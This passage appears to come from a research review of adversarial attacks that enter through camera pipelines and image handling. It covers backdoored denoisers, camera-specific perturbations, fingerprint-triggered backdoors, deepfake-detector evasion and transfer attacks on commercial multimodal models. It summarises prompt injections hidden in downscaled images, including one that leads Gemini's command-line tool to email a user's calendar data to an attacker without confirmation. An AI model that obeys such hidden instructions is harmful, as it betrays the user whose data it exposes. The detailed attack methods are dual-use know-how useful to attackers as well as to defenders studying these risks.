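These rates are high for an attack on models that the attacker has never seen. *I2I Backdoor* computed its harmful pattern on one classifier, ResNet152, and tested it on three others, including the closely related ResNet50. BadSR didn't use a classifier to create its attack, since its hidden target depends only on the features of a super-resolution network. But it tested classifiers on CIFAR-10, whose tiny pictures in ten classes are very different from phone photos.

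The success rates include some pictures that the classifier would have misread without the attack. In BadSR's best case, the classifier misread 78.6% of the triggered pictures and 10.6% of the ordinary ones. Excluding such pictures lowers the success rate only slightly, to roughly 76%.

More seriously, neither study reports what happens when a triggered picture goes through a network without a backdoor. This matters most for BadSR, because its trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation that makes super-resolution networks perform badly, and some of the errors might occur without any backdoor. *I2I Backdoor* also gives no quality score for the denoised pictures that carry the harmful pattern, so it's unclear how clean they look.

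Adversarial training of the downstream models gave only partial protection against *I2I Backdoor*. It reduced the attack's success rate to 36–46% for classifiers and 45–60% for detectors, and it lowered the models' normal performance by about 3 points.

### Reference pictures and purification

Some super-resolution networks copy fine texture from a second picture, called the reference. In *BadRefSR*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) hid the trigger in the reference picture, which users rarely inspect because it doesn't appear in the result. The poisoned network then outputs a picture the attacker chose. Yang and colleagues didn't test any downstream model.

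They write that most of their triggers succeeded when 20% of the data was poisoned, but this is true of only one of their two networks. With a photo filter as the trigger, the first network reproduced the attacker's picture with an SSIM of about 0.95. The second never scored above 0.40 with any trigger. A trigger made of colour shifts also failed on the first network, perhaps because its training randomly varied the pictures' colours. A phone's pipeline also changes colours, so such a trigger might not survive it.

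A backdoor can also be built into a network that repairs attacked pictures. Adversarial purification passes every picture through a diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations before classification. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces DIFF2, which trains a backdoor into this model. Pictures containing the trigger mislead the classifier after purification. The model still cleans other pictures, including ones with ordinary adversarial perturbations, so testing it on those doesn't easily reveal the backdoor.

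### How does the trigger get into the picture?

All of these backdoor attacks add the trigger to a digital file. That is realistic for a program that processes pictures from strangers, such as the upscaler in a messaging app, because the sender can prepare the file. The trigger can survive some compression on the way. *I2I Backdoor* suggests using its method to send secret pictures, which the receiver recovers by passing a triggered photograph through the backdoored network. When the triggered photograph was compressed to 40% quality, the recovered picture still had an SSIM of 0.94 with the secret one.

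A camera's denoiser receives its input from the sensor, so to trigger the backdoor, an attacker would have to place the pattern in the scene or insert it between the sensor and the denoiser. A pattern of at most 15 levels, aligned with the pixel grid, is hard to paint on a stop sign, and the lens, noise and demosaicking would alter it. An attacker who can insert data behind the sensor could change the picture directly and wouldn't need a backdoor. A visible object or an unusual colour might work better as a trigger, but these studies didn't photograph any triggers.

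Triggers can also take time to make. BadSR's published algorithm computes a new one for each picture, which took 71 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. Whoever prepares the triggered picture has to run this optimisation, though the device does not. *I2I Backdoor* avoids the per-picture computation by using a universal trigger.

### Three designs compared

| | Optimised per picture | Fixed colour settings | Backdoored network |
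|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Control of software that handles every photograph, and a classifier to compute gradients on | One change to the ISP's settings | Control of the network or some of its training data, and a way to insert the trigger |
| Extra computing in the device | Up to 10 rounds of gradients per picture | None | None |
| Pictures affected | Any the attacker chooses | All | Those with the trigger |
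| Visibility | Some loss of quality | Obviously wrong colours | Almost no change to ordinary pictures |
| Tested on a real camera | No | Yes, filming a monitor | No |

An attack is harder to notice if it works selectively. Fixed settings make the recogniser fail all the time, so its owner would notice without looking at any pictures. A backdoored network fails only under a chosen condition, so it passes an ordinary accuracy test. An attacker who controls the firmware could switch CamPro's settings on only at certain times or places, but that needs extra code, which an inspector could find. A backdoored network doesn't need this code because the condition is spread over millions of weights.

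None of these studies builds an adversarial attack into a single fixed denoiser so that it works without a trigger. CamPro and the fixed 3-by-3 filter of Warnecke and Rieck need no trigger, but neither denoises, and the filter is also visible at its strongest. *I2I Backdoor* comes closest. An attacker could leave out its trigger and train the denoiser to add the harmful pattern to every picture. But the pattern would be the same in every picture, so averaging many photographs would expose it. If a pixel typically varies by 60 levels from one photograph to the next, averaging 1,000 photographs reduces that variation to about 2 levels, while a fixed pattern keeps its full strength.

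A better-hidden version would train one denoiser to compute a different perturbation for each picture in a single pass. Its training objective could be the denoising error minus a multiple of the classifier's loss, averaged over many photographs. The attacker could then install the network once, and the device would need no gradients or classifier. To show that this works, someone would have to report the SSIM and the success rate together, on photographs and against classifiers that weren't used in training.

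## Can an honest camera pipeline be turned against the model behind it?

Yes, an attacker who never touches the pipeline can still choose an input that its normal processing turns into a harmful picture. The input may be altered RAW data, a scene in front of the lens, or an image file that a program will later shrink.

Researchers studying adversarial attacks usually skip this stage. They perturb a finished picture and pass it straight to the model, or they photograph a printed pattern and assume it survives the camera. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) showed in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* that the camera matters by computing perturbations that fool a classifier behind one ISP but rarely affect the same classifier behind another.

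### How can a perturbation work in only one camera?

A two-pixel example shows the principle. Suppose a model's score is the first pixel minus half the second. Camera A leaves both pixels unchanged. Camera B has a crude denoiser that replaces both with their average.

If an attacker raises the first pixel by 4 and lowers the second by 4, the score behind camera A rises by 6. Behind camera B the two changes cancel, so the score stays the same. If the attacker instead raises the pixels by 2 and 4, the score behind camera A doesn't change, because 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. Camera B averages these changes to a rise of 3 in both pixels, which raises the score by 1.5. So the same averaging step removes one perturbation and makes another effective.

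A real picture has many thousands of pixels, which leaves far more room for such combinations. Phan and colleagues needed gradients to find them, so they trained a neural network to imitate each hardware ISP, as Li and Chen later did. The network's first layer does simple demosaicking, and the rest condenses the picture and expands it again. Training minimized the average difference between the network's output and the real ISP's.

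The imitations produced convincing pictures but often poor gradients. A network can reproduce ordinary photographs well without learning how the ISP responds to a small, odd change in its input, and the attack depends on that response. So the researchers retrained each imitation on the pictures they wanted to attack:

1. They computed a perturbation against the imitation, at a randomly chosen strength.
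2. They ran the perturbed RAW image through the real ISP and recorded the output.
3. They repeated this for every picture, added the new pairs to the training data and trained the imitation further.

In one example, an attack computed with the original imitation failed on the real ISP, while one computed with the retrained imitation produced the intended label, "Shetland". The attacker doesn't need to see inside the ISP, but needs a copy of it that accepts RAW data the attacker has chosen.

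To spare the other cameras, the attack looks for the perturbation δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f(x + δ), t) + Σᵢ L(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x))

Here x is the RAW image, t is the label the attacker wants, and f is the classifier behind the targeted ISP. Each fᵢ is the same classifier behind an ISP that the attacker wants to leave unaffected. L is the cross-entropy loss, which shrinks as the classifier's output approaches the desired one. The first term pushes the classifier's output for the targeted camera towards t. Each of the other terms is smallest when the classifier gives the perturbed picture the same probabilities as the original. A fixed limit on the change to each RAW value keeps δ small, and the search takes 30 steps.

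### The results on two hardware ISPs

Phan and colleagues showed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor and photographed them with an industrial camera. They then added the perturbation to the captured RAW data on a computer, so this test didn't show that the attack can enter through the lens. The RAW data went through one of four ISPs and then to ResNet-101, a classifier the researchers had adapted to the ISPs' output.

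Two of the ISPs were hardware, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali C71. The other two were simple programs, one that only does demosaicking and one that also applies a bilateral filter, the edge-preserving denoiser described earlier. The table compares the camera-specific attack with an ordinary one that isn't designed to leave any camera unaffected. All figures are percentages.

| ISP under attack | Other ISP | Ordinary attack: success | Ordinary attack: errors behind other ISP | Camera-specific attack: success | Camera-specific attack: errors behind other ISP |
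|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | ARM Mali C71 | 93.5 | 28.4 | 92.2 | 4.3 |
| ARM Mali C71 | Movidius Myriad 2 | 94.4 | 34.3 | 93.8 | 4.8 |
| Demosaicking and denoising | Demosaicking only | 97.3 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 0.0 |
| Demosaicking only | Demosaicking and denoising | 98.2 | 40.4 | 98.2 | 0.0 |

An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave one particular label, picked at random beforehand. This is a harder test than Pasadena's, which counted any wrong label as a success. Making the attack spare the other cameras lowered its success rate by no more than 1.3 points.

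The two software ISPs differ only in the denoising step. One perturbation fooled the classifier almost every time when the denoiser ran and never when it didn't, and another did the reverse. The hardware ISPs still produced a few unwanted errors, probably because the attack had to use approximations of them, whereas it could use exact gradients for the software ISPs.

The attacker must know which cameras to spare and include each of them in the sum. Phan and colleagues don't report what happens behind a camera that the attacker left out. The ordinary attack may better indicate what would happen there. It caused errors on 28% to 34% of the pictures behind the other hardware ISP.

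In a second experiment, the perturbation did enter through the lens. Phan and colleagues altered the pictures on the monitor and photographed them through two lenses, a commercial Fujinon and a simple three-element design, which both fed the same ARM ISP. The imitation network now had to imitate the whole path from screen to finished picture. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time with the targeted lens and caused errors on fewer than 10% of the pictures taken with the other.

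The change on the screen could be as large as 0.08, or about 20 levels out of 255 if the scale runs from 0 to 1. The perturbation had to be stronger because capturing a scene weakens it. Phan and colleagues think the attack exploits differences in how much fine detail each lens passes. But the camera stood on a tripod facing a monitor, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the attack would work on a stop sign seen from a moving car.

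A laboratory that tests a recognition model by perturbing finished pictures can miss attacks that only become effective in the ISP. Starting from RAW images isn't enough if they go through a different ISP, as the 0.0% entries in the table show. The laboratory can also count attacks that the real camera would have erased. A robustness score therefore applies to a model together with the pipeline used in the test, and a firmware update that changes the denoiser could make the score out of date.

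### Pictures that change when they shrink

Some attacks target the step after the ISP, when a program shrinks the picture to the model's input size. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest. Take a row of eight pixels, all with a brightness of 200. Shrinking it to two pixels might keep the first and the fifth. If an attacker sets those two to 30, the full-size row is

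30, 200, 200, 200, 30, 200, 200, 200

which is still mostly bright. The small row is 30, 30, which is almost black. In two dimensions, the same reduction keeps one pixel in 16. Shrinking a 12-megapixel photograph to 224 by 224 pixels this way keeps only about 0.4% of them, so an attacker who controls those pixels controls everything the model receives.

Other methods mix several neighbouring pixels but often give most of the weight to a few of them. An attacker can then solve for the changes that produce the desired small picture.

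Li and Chen moved this attack to the RAW image. Their method adjusts the RAW data to make two differences small:

(full-size picture − original picture)² + c · (shrunken picture − hidden picture)²

Both terms are averages over all pixels, and the calculation includes the ISP's processing. A larger c reproduces the hidden picture better but leaves more visible traces in the full-size picture. Li and Chen recommend setting c to 2.5.

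They tested this on OpenISP, a software pipeline. With both nearest-neighbour and bicubic scaling, the classifier gave every shrunken picture the hidden picture's label. The attack also worked every time on three other classifiers and Baidu's animal-recognition service. The shrunken picture really does show the other animal, so a competent model will name it. The attacker needs to know the input size and the scaling method, but not the model.

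The traces are harder to judge. Li and Chen set a limit of 0.025 on the average difference between the original and altered RAW data. With bicubic scaling, two of the five hidden pictures exceeded this limit on average. The paper reports no test with viewers. Average or median filtering of the RAW data reduced the attack's success to zero, and a phone's own denoising might have a similar effect.

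### Do shrinking attacks work on deployed AI products?

The security company Trail of Bits (2025), in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, demonstrated shrinking attacks on several products that accept pictures, including Google's Gemini (in its web, programming and command-line versions), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark. The hidden content was a prompt injection, which is text that a chatbot wrongly treats as an instruction.

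In the main demonstration, a user gives the command-line version of Gemini a harmless-looking picture. The software shrinks the picture, which turns part of its dark background red and makes black text readable. The user sees no preview of this smaller version. The text is an instruction to email the user's calendar data to the attacker, and the model carries it out through Zapier, a service that connects apps. This worked because the default settings for the Zapier connection let the model act without the user's confirmation.

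The demonstration is good evidence that commercial products shrink pictures in ways an attacker can exploit. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so it's unclear how reliably the attack works. The company also had to identify each product's scaling method first, by uploading test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles.

Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, report much higher reliability than their evidence supports. Their method adds random noise to a picture, sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash and adjusts the noise according to the answer. They tested only 20 pictures and report success in 87% and 91% of trials with two search procedures, but the abstract gives 84.5%. The typical change was 18 to 22 levels out of 255, nearly as strong as the grain in most of the Pasadena tests, although they call it imperceptible. The success rate also equals the share of trials in which the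 model gave any unintended response, so noise alone may explain some of the successes.

In a larger study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to hide words in scenes full of texture, such as woven cloth or reptile scales. Shrinking the image removes much of the fine texture but leaves the coarser shapes of the letters. The attack doesn't depend on discarded pixels, so a more careful scaling method probably wouldn't stop it.

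An attack succeeded if a model failed to report the hidden text at 512 by 512 pixels but reported it at 64 by 64. Across 300 pictures, attacks succeeded 58% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60% with GPT-4o, 63% with Qwen3.5-Plus and 54% with Gemini 3 Flash, for an average of 58.75%.

But the researchers chose the extreme reduction to 64 pixels as a stress test and don't claim that deployed models use it. At 128 pixels the average fell to 17.7%, and at 224 pixels, a common input size for older classifiers, it fell to 6.9%. When the researchers placed the pictures on web pages for AI agents to browse, the hidden text changed the agents' behaviour in only about 4% of cases, so a model can evidently read an instruction without following it.

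### Making the denoiser fail

An attacker can also attack the denoiser itself. Ning, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack*, hid a small perturbation in the noise so that a neural denoiser would clean the picture badly. Their method, denoising-PGD, changes a noisy picture in five small steps, each of which increases the difference between the denoiser's output and the clean original. The noise has a standard deviation of 25 levels, and the perturbation may change a pixel by only about 3, so the noisy picture looks the same.

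One target was DnCNN, a widely used denoising network. Its average PSNR on 12 greyscale test pictures fell from 29.8 to 29.0 decibels. DnCNN-B, a version that works without knowing the noise level, dropped much further, from 29.8 to 25.8 decibels. Its SSIM fell from 0.86 to 0.64, and its typical error rose from about 8 grey levels to 13. Ordinary random noise of the same total strength didn't cause this damage, so the effect depends on the perturbation's direction as well as its size.

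Ning and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that current neural denoisers share almost the same set of adversarial pictures. Perturbations computed for DnCNN lowered the PSNR of three other denoisers by 0.7 to 0.9 decibels. Those computed for DnCNN-B lowered the PSNR of a similar network by 2.6 decibels, but they lowered that of four denoisers of other types by at most 0.15, and one of the four improved slightly. BM3D, a classical method without a neural network, showed some resistance.

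The method is hard to use against a camera because it computes the perturbation for one particular noisy picture and also needs the clean original. An attacker who prepares a scene in advance has neither, since the noise is different in every exposure. A denoiser that leaves patches of noise would probably also make a classifier less accurate, but Ning and colleagues measured only picture quality.

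### When the camera is the trigger

The backdoored denoisers described earlier needed someone to add a trigger to the picture. *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging* (Guo, Qian and co-authors, 2023) describes a trigger that an ordinary phone adds by itself. The backdoor is in a classifier, not the camera pipeline. The classifier works normally on photos from most phones but gives one fixed label to any photo taken with a particular phone.

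This is possible because cameras leave different traces in their pictures. They estimate missing colours, set the white balance and compress files differently, and each sensor has small defects. Together these traces form a camera fingerprint. Nobody has to change a pixel to activate the backdoor, so inspecting the picture for signs of tampering wouldn't help.

The researchers used ten phones to take 20,000 photographs of ten kinds of objects, plus 1,500 photographs of other objects for a separate test. The attacker controls the training and gives all the training pictures from one phone the same wrong label. Ordinary classifiers were hard to train this way, because they mostly learn what a picture shows and overlook faint camera traces. The researchers solved this in three steps:

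1. They trained a network to recognise pictures from the chosen phone.
2. They used part of that network to build a "teacher", a classifier that also contains the backdoor.
3. They trained an ordinary classifier to imitate the teacher.

With ResNet18 as the ordinary classifier, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of new pictures of the ten kinds of objects and on 95.1% of pictures of other objects. Accuracy on pictures from the other nine phones was 92.2%, about the same as for a classifier without the backdoor. The attack's success rate exceeded 90% on all four classifier designs. When the researchers trained the ResNet18 version further to try to remove the backdoor, the success rate dropped sharply at first, then recovered and settled above 90%.

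It's less clear what sets off the backdoor. The ten phones were all different models, so the classifier may recognise the phone model's processing or the individual device, including dirt on its lens. Testing a second phone of the same model would settle this. A trigger shared by a whole model would affect all of its owners, while one tied to a single device would suit an attacker who carries that phone. A camera update that changes the processing might also disable the trigger, but the experiments don't cover this.

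### Camera processing as a disguise

A deepfake detector is a program that decides whether a picture came from a camera or from an AI image generator. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ISPCloak*, argue that such detectors look for traces of the generator and don't check for the traces of a real camera. Their attack adds camera traces to generated pictures. It needs no gradients and sends no queries to the detector:

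1. A denoising network estimates the fine patterns left by the image generator, and the attack subtracts some of them, mainly around edges and texture.
2. A second network runs an ISP in reverse and turns the picture into an approximate RAW image.
3. The attack adds shot noise and read noise to the RAW image, with a limit on the change to each value.
4. The second network then runs forwards and produces a normal colour picture.

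The "camera" in this attack is a model trained to imitate an ISP, and no real camera was used. The table shows how often, in percent, the attack made four published detectors classify a generated or manipulated picture as real. GenImage and WildFake contain fully generated pictures, and FaceForensics++ contains altered faces.

| Detector | GenImage | WildFake | FaceForensics++ |
|---|---|---|---|
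| AIDE | 86.6 | 97.1 | 82.6 |
| SAFE | 81.5 | 99.7 | 95.6 |
| C2P-CLIP | 81.2 | 75.1 | 64.5 |
| LGrad | 59.1 | 54.9 | 87.7 |

On GenImage, ISPCloak beat the best of four rival attacks by 0.1 to 10 points, depending on the detector. It processed 1,000 pictures in 32 seconds on one graphics card. The altered pictures had an SSIM of 0.91 and a PSNR of 35.6 decibels, which means a typical pixel changed by about 4 levels. The paper doesn't report how many generated pictures the detectors missed without an attack.

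The attack clearly works, but the explanation for it is doubtful. Zhao, Qin and colleagues attribute its success to realistic camera noise, which in RAW data grows with brightness. They also tested partial versions against SAFE on GenImage:

| Version | Success (%) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing generator traces only | 38.4 | 53.0 |
| The same, plus the ISP network without noise | 39.3 | 51.5 |
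| The same, plus both kinds of noise without the ISP network | 62.7 | 44.3 |
| ISP network with shot noise only | 46.3 | 35.7 |
| ISP network with read noise only | 80.6 | 35.5 |
| Full attack | 81.5 | 35.6 |

Leaving out shot noise, the part that grows with brightness, weakens the attack by less than one point. The published settings may explain this. The noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.075, but each change is limited to 0.006. If both numbers use the same scale, as the formulas imply, about 94% or more of the random values exceed the limit, and the attack cuts them to exactly +0.006 or −0.006. The resulting noise is almost equally strong in bright and dark areas of the RAW image, which matches the paper's description of the unrealistic noise in generated pictures.

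The ISP network's contribution is also uncertain. Adding it raises success from 62.7% to 81.5%, but it also makes the typical change to a pixel almost three times as large. Stronger changes fool the detector more often anyway, since doubling the limit on the noise raised success to 98.9%. Isolating the effect of camera processing would require adding equally strong noise to the finished picture and comparing the success rates. Until someone does that, ISPCloak is better evidence that these detectors are sensitive to faint noise than that camera traces make them mistake its pictures for real photographs.

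## What would it take to use such an attack on real phones and current vision models?

An attacker would need write access to an image-processing step, enough computing time for each picture, a way to fool a model they can't see inside, and a change to the picture that survives compression and resizing. Criminals have already placed malicious code in signed tablet firmware, and researchers can already make commercial models from 2026 misdescribe most test pictures. But nobody appears to have combined these abilities, and there seems to be no public report of an adversarial denoiser in a shipped phone or camera.

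### Who can change the imaging code?

A phone's imaging code comes from several companies. The chip maker designs the hardware ISP and supplies the software that controls it. The phone maker tunes the colours and noise reduction and may add its own neural networks. Outside firms sell libraries for tasks such as opening image files, and the camera app may correct the picture again. An employee of any of these companies, or someone who broke into one, could change a processing step.

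An attacker's options depend on which part of the phone's hardware or software they control. A hardware ISP quickly applies a fixed series of operations, so someone who controls its settings can distort the colours of every picture, as CamPro does, but can't run an optimisation for each photograph. Pasadena needs that optimisation, so it would have to run as software on the phone's main processor, graphics processor or AI chip. An ordinary camera app can alter the pictures it takes, but not those taken by other apps.

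### Malicious firmware and image files

*Divide and conquer*, by the security company Kaspersky, describes Keenadu, malicious code in the firmware of Android tablets from several brands. Kaspersky calls it a backdoor, meaning hidden remote access rather than behaviour trained into a model. Keenadu sits in a library that every Android app loads, so a copy runs inside every app. Its operators can also grant any app any permission.

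The Alldocube firmware that Kaspersky examined carried valid digital signatures. The attackers had put their code in a source-code folder for closed components from the chip maker MediaTek, which has no such component. Kaspersky concludes that the code most likely entered while the firmware was being built, and that the tablet makers may not have known. One Alldocube model had clean firmware at first, in November 2023, but every later version up to May 2024 contained Keenadu. So a device that is clean when it leaves the factory can become infected through an official update. Alldocube has since issued versions that Kaspersky found clean.

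The Record's *New backdoor found in Android tablets* reports that Kaspersky counted more than 13,700 affected users. Sophos, another security company, also detected Keenadu on Android devices in late February 2026. In some firmware versions, the attackers had built it into the tablet's facial recognition service, which is the closest this case comes to an attack on image processing. The add-on programs Kaspersky obtained made money from browser searches, app installations and advertisements.

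Attackers have also broken into phones through the code that opens pictures. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found spyware hidden in DNG files, a format for RAW images. The files exploited a flaw in Samsung's image-processing library. Their names suggest that the attackers sent them through WhatsApp, and the victim may not have had to tap anything. The earliest known file dates from July 2024. Samsung learned of the flaw that September and fixed it in April 2025. Later that year, Samsung fixed a second flaw in the same library, and Apple fixed one in its own code for DNG files.

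Samsung's library opens image files and isn't the camera's denoiser. But text in the recovered spyware suggests that it could load more code, inject it into running programs and loosen the rules that keep programs apart. An attacker who could do this might also reach the imaging software. Unit 42 recovered only part of the spyware, and the abilities it found are for spying, such as recording calls and stealing photos.

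Both cases show that attackers can get access, but neither report describes altered photographs or an altered imaging network. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Public complaints from tablet owners about suspicious network queries led Kaspersky to Alldocube's firmware, but an adversarial denoiser wouldn't have to contact a server. If the denoiser were a neural network, the attacker might change only its weights, which malware scanners could miss because they mostly look for malicious code.

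### False camera feeds

Fraudsters already tamper with the path between camera and recognition model by using false camera feeds. A bank that opens accounts online may compare a live selfie video with the customer's identity document. To get past this check, a fraudster obtains a stolen or forged document, makes a matching video with a face-swapping program, and uses an injection tool to feed that video to the bank's app instead of the camera's output. The fraudster has easy access to the path because they own the phone.

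The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) covers eight injection tools and 17 face-swapping programs collected from darknet forums, Telegram and other social media. Three of the injection tools were free, and the others cost between about $10 and $3,000. Most of the injection tools seemed unable to defeat modern identity checks reliably, because these checks look for signs of tampering with the app and ask the person to make unpredictable movements. Only five of the face-swapping programs could work in real time, judging by their makers' claims, since the researchers didn't test them. The collection ended in April 2025.

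iProov's *2026 Threat Intelligence* (2026) puts the rise in injection attacks on Apple's mobile devices at 1,151% between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, or about 12.5 times as many. iProov sells identity checks and did the counting itself, and a percentage this large can describe a rise from a very small number.

### Can an attacker fool a current model without seeing inside it?

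The main Pasadena tests used old classifiers, but many programs now send pictures to multimodal models (language models that also accept images), such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Attackers can't see the internals of these three, so unless they send thousands of queries, they have to build the attack on another model and rely on it transferring.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which several later attacks build on. The attacker chooses a source picture and a target picture, and wants the model to describe the source as if it were the target. The attack uses three versions of CLIP as substitute models. CLIP is a freely available network that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. The lists for two similar pictures point in similar directions. The attack measures this with cosine similarity,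 which is 1 when the directions are the same.

Each of the attack's 300 steps works like this:

1. The attack cuts a random piece out of the altered source picture, covering at least half of it, and enlarges the piece to full size.
2. Each substitute computes the cosine similarity between this piece and the target picture, or a random piece of the target.
3. The attack shifts every pixel value in the piece by about one level in the direction that raises the average similarity. No value may end up more than 16 levels out of 255 from where it started.

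The random cropping matters most. Without it, the source and target became more similar as measured by the substitute models, but the attack mostly failed on the commercial models, probably because the perturbation had adapted to peculiarities of the substitutes. With cropping, many overlapping parts of the picture each have to resemble the target on their own.

To score the attack, Li and colleagues had the tested model describe both the attacked picture and the target picture, then used a language model to rate how similar the descriptions were, from 0 to 1. They counted any score above 0.3 as a success. The attack succeeded on 95% of the pictures with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78% with Gemini 2.0 and 29% with Claude 3.5. The researchers also labelled each target by hand with keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o's descriptions matched more than half of the keywords for 54% of the pictures,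 and all of them for only 13%. So the attack moved GPT-4o's description towards the target for 95% of the pictures, but the description usually didn't match the target closely.

M-Attack does worse on newer models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reran it on six commercial models and measured an average success rate of 34.8%. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured 36.2% on ten. Stricter scoring explains part of the decline, at least in the first paper, which required a similarity of 0.5.

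Both teams then did much better with attacks of their own. Jia and colleagues' attack, IAU-FOA, compares the two pictures part by part as well as overall. It sorts the small patches of each picture into ten groups by their features, matches the source's groups to the target's, and gives less influence to groups without a good match. IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on the same six models.

In August 2026 Jia and colleagues tested five newer models with 1,000 pairs of pictures each. The table gives success rates in percent for IAU-FOA and the two strongest competing attacks, one of which is an improved version of M-Attack.

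| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

Chance explains very little of this. Unlike in the Pasadena tests, an ordinary error counts as a success only if it produces the subject the attacker chose. In the main test on six models, the two weakest attacks made the description match the target less than 1% of the time.

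O-Attack, by Nie and colleagues, averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. Earlier attacks mostly used only CLIP's final output, whereas O-Attack uses several of CLIP's last layers and also compares the picture with written descriptions. Nie and colleagues write that it can get unsafe pictures past content moderation, and that letting a model reason for longer is not a reliable defence. M-Attack also did about as well on reasoning models as on ordinary ones. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the reasoning uses only text, so the model has already misread the picture before it starts to reason.

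A newer model isn't necessarily harder to fool. In 2025, Claude resisted M-Attack better than the other models. When Jia and colleagues reran the attack, it had its highest success rate, 53.5%, on Claude Opus 4.8, even though they scored it more strictly. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that a different attack succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

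All these teams were promoting their own methods, so the exact ranking of the attacks is uncertain. But more than one team has fooled commercial models from 2026 most of the time without access to their internals. An attacker doesn't need to know which model will receive the picture, as long as that model processes pictures in roughly the same way as the substitute models.

### Why don't these success rates carry over to a denoiser?

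Nobody appears to have tested an adversarial denoiser on a current multimodal model. The attacks above can add any pattern within their limit to any part of a picture. For example, they draw faint shapes into a clear sky to make it look like part of a market scene. A denoiser that only averages neighbouring pixels can't do this in an even area. A denoiser that could would need weights that don't add up to one, or would have to output pixel values directly.

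The source pictures were also clean, so the attacks didn't have to remove any noise. A denoiser's output has to look clean, which limits how strong the perturbation can be. Li and colleagues tested M-Attack at three strengths, so we can roughly estimate how much each would lower picture quality. Suppose an attacker adds the perturbation to a picture with a PSNR of 31.2 decibels, the score of Mildenhall and colleagues' denoiser at the strongest noise in its training range. The last column of the table shows the resulting PSNR, assuming that the perturbation is unrelated to the denoiser's own errors. The success rates are Li and colleagues' results on clean pictures, in percent.

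| Largest change (levels) | Typical change (levels) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 | Estimated PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 26 | 11 | 1 | 30.7 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 82 | 46 | 5 | 29.4 |
| 16 | 9.2 | 95 | 78 | 29 | 26.9 |

The noisy frames in that denoising test had a PSNR of only 19.8 decibels, so even the strongest attack would leave the picture much cleaner than before. However, an engineer who compared it with an unmodified denoiser's output would find a loss of more than 4 decibels. At the weakest setting the loss is only half a decibel, but the attack fails on about three quarters of the pictures even with GPT-4o. IAU-FOA might do better at this strength, but Jia and colleagues' main results all use the limit of 16 levels.

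An attacker who only needs the model to give a wrong answer, not to name a particular subject, might succeed more often. The models in the tests had to give a general description of the picture, so the results don't show how often the same attacks would fool a face recogniser or a car's pedestrian detector.

### How much computing would each picture take?

Pasadena computes gradients through one classifier at most 10 times per picture. M-Attack needs 300 steps with three substitute models, or 900 gradient computations. IAU-FOA uses five substitute models and five versions of the picture with different brightness and colour, so its 300 steps require about 7,500 computations. Jia and colleagues ran IAU-FOA on an H100, a data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Their pictures measured 224 by 224 pixels, and a 12-megapixel photograph has about 240 times as many pixels.

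Neither team reports how long its attack takes on a phone. The attack would be least practical on video, because at 30 frames a second it would have only 33 milliseconds for each frame. There is more time if the phone uploads a photograph later, and malicious software could process it while the phone is charging. The software could also send the photograph to a server to be processed, but this would create the kind of network traffic that drew attention to Keenadu.

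A faster way is to train a network that produces the perturbation in a single pass, as the earlier method AnyAttack does. AnyAttack fooled GPT-4o on 42% of the pictures in Li and colleagues' tests, but averaged only 0.6% on six newer models in Jia and colleagues' tests, which scored success more strictly. The low rate is a problem for an attacker who wants to build the attack into a denoiser, because a phone could most easily handle a network that runs once per picture.

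Another option is to compute one perturbation in advance and use it on many pictures. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) presents this approach as the first of its kind to make closed commercial models misidentify pictures as a chosen target. The phone would need almost no extra computation per picture, but anyone who averaged enough photographs would see the fixed pattern.

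### Does the change survive compression and resizing?

Jia and colleagues applied six kinds of processing to their altered pictures before giving them to the six commercial models. They used 100 pairs of pictures per model. Without processing, IAU-FOA succeeded on 85.5% of the pairs, compared with 75.0% of the full 1,000, so these pairs were easier than average.

| Processing | IAU-FOA success (%) |
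|---|---|
| None | 85.5 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 80.3 |
| Fewer colours (4 bits per channel) | 77.8 |
| Smoothing that preserves edges (total variation) | 73.7 |
| ComDefend, a network that compresses the picture and rebuilds it | 61.8 |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 60.5 |
| DISCO, a network that removes perturbations | 58.7 |

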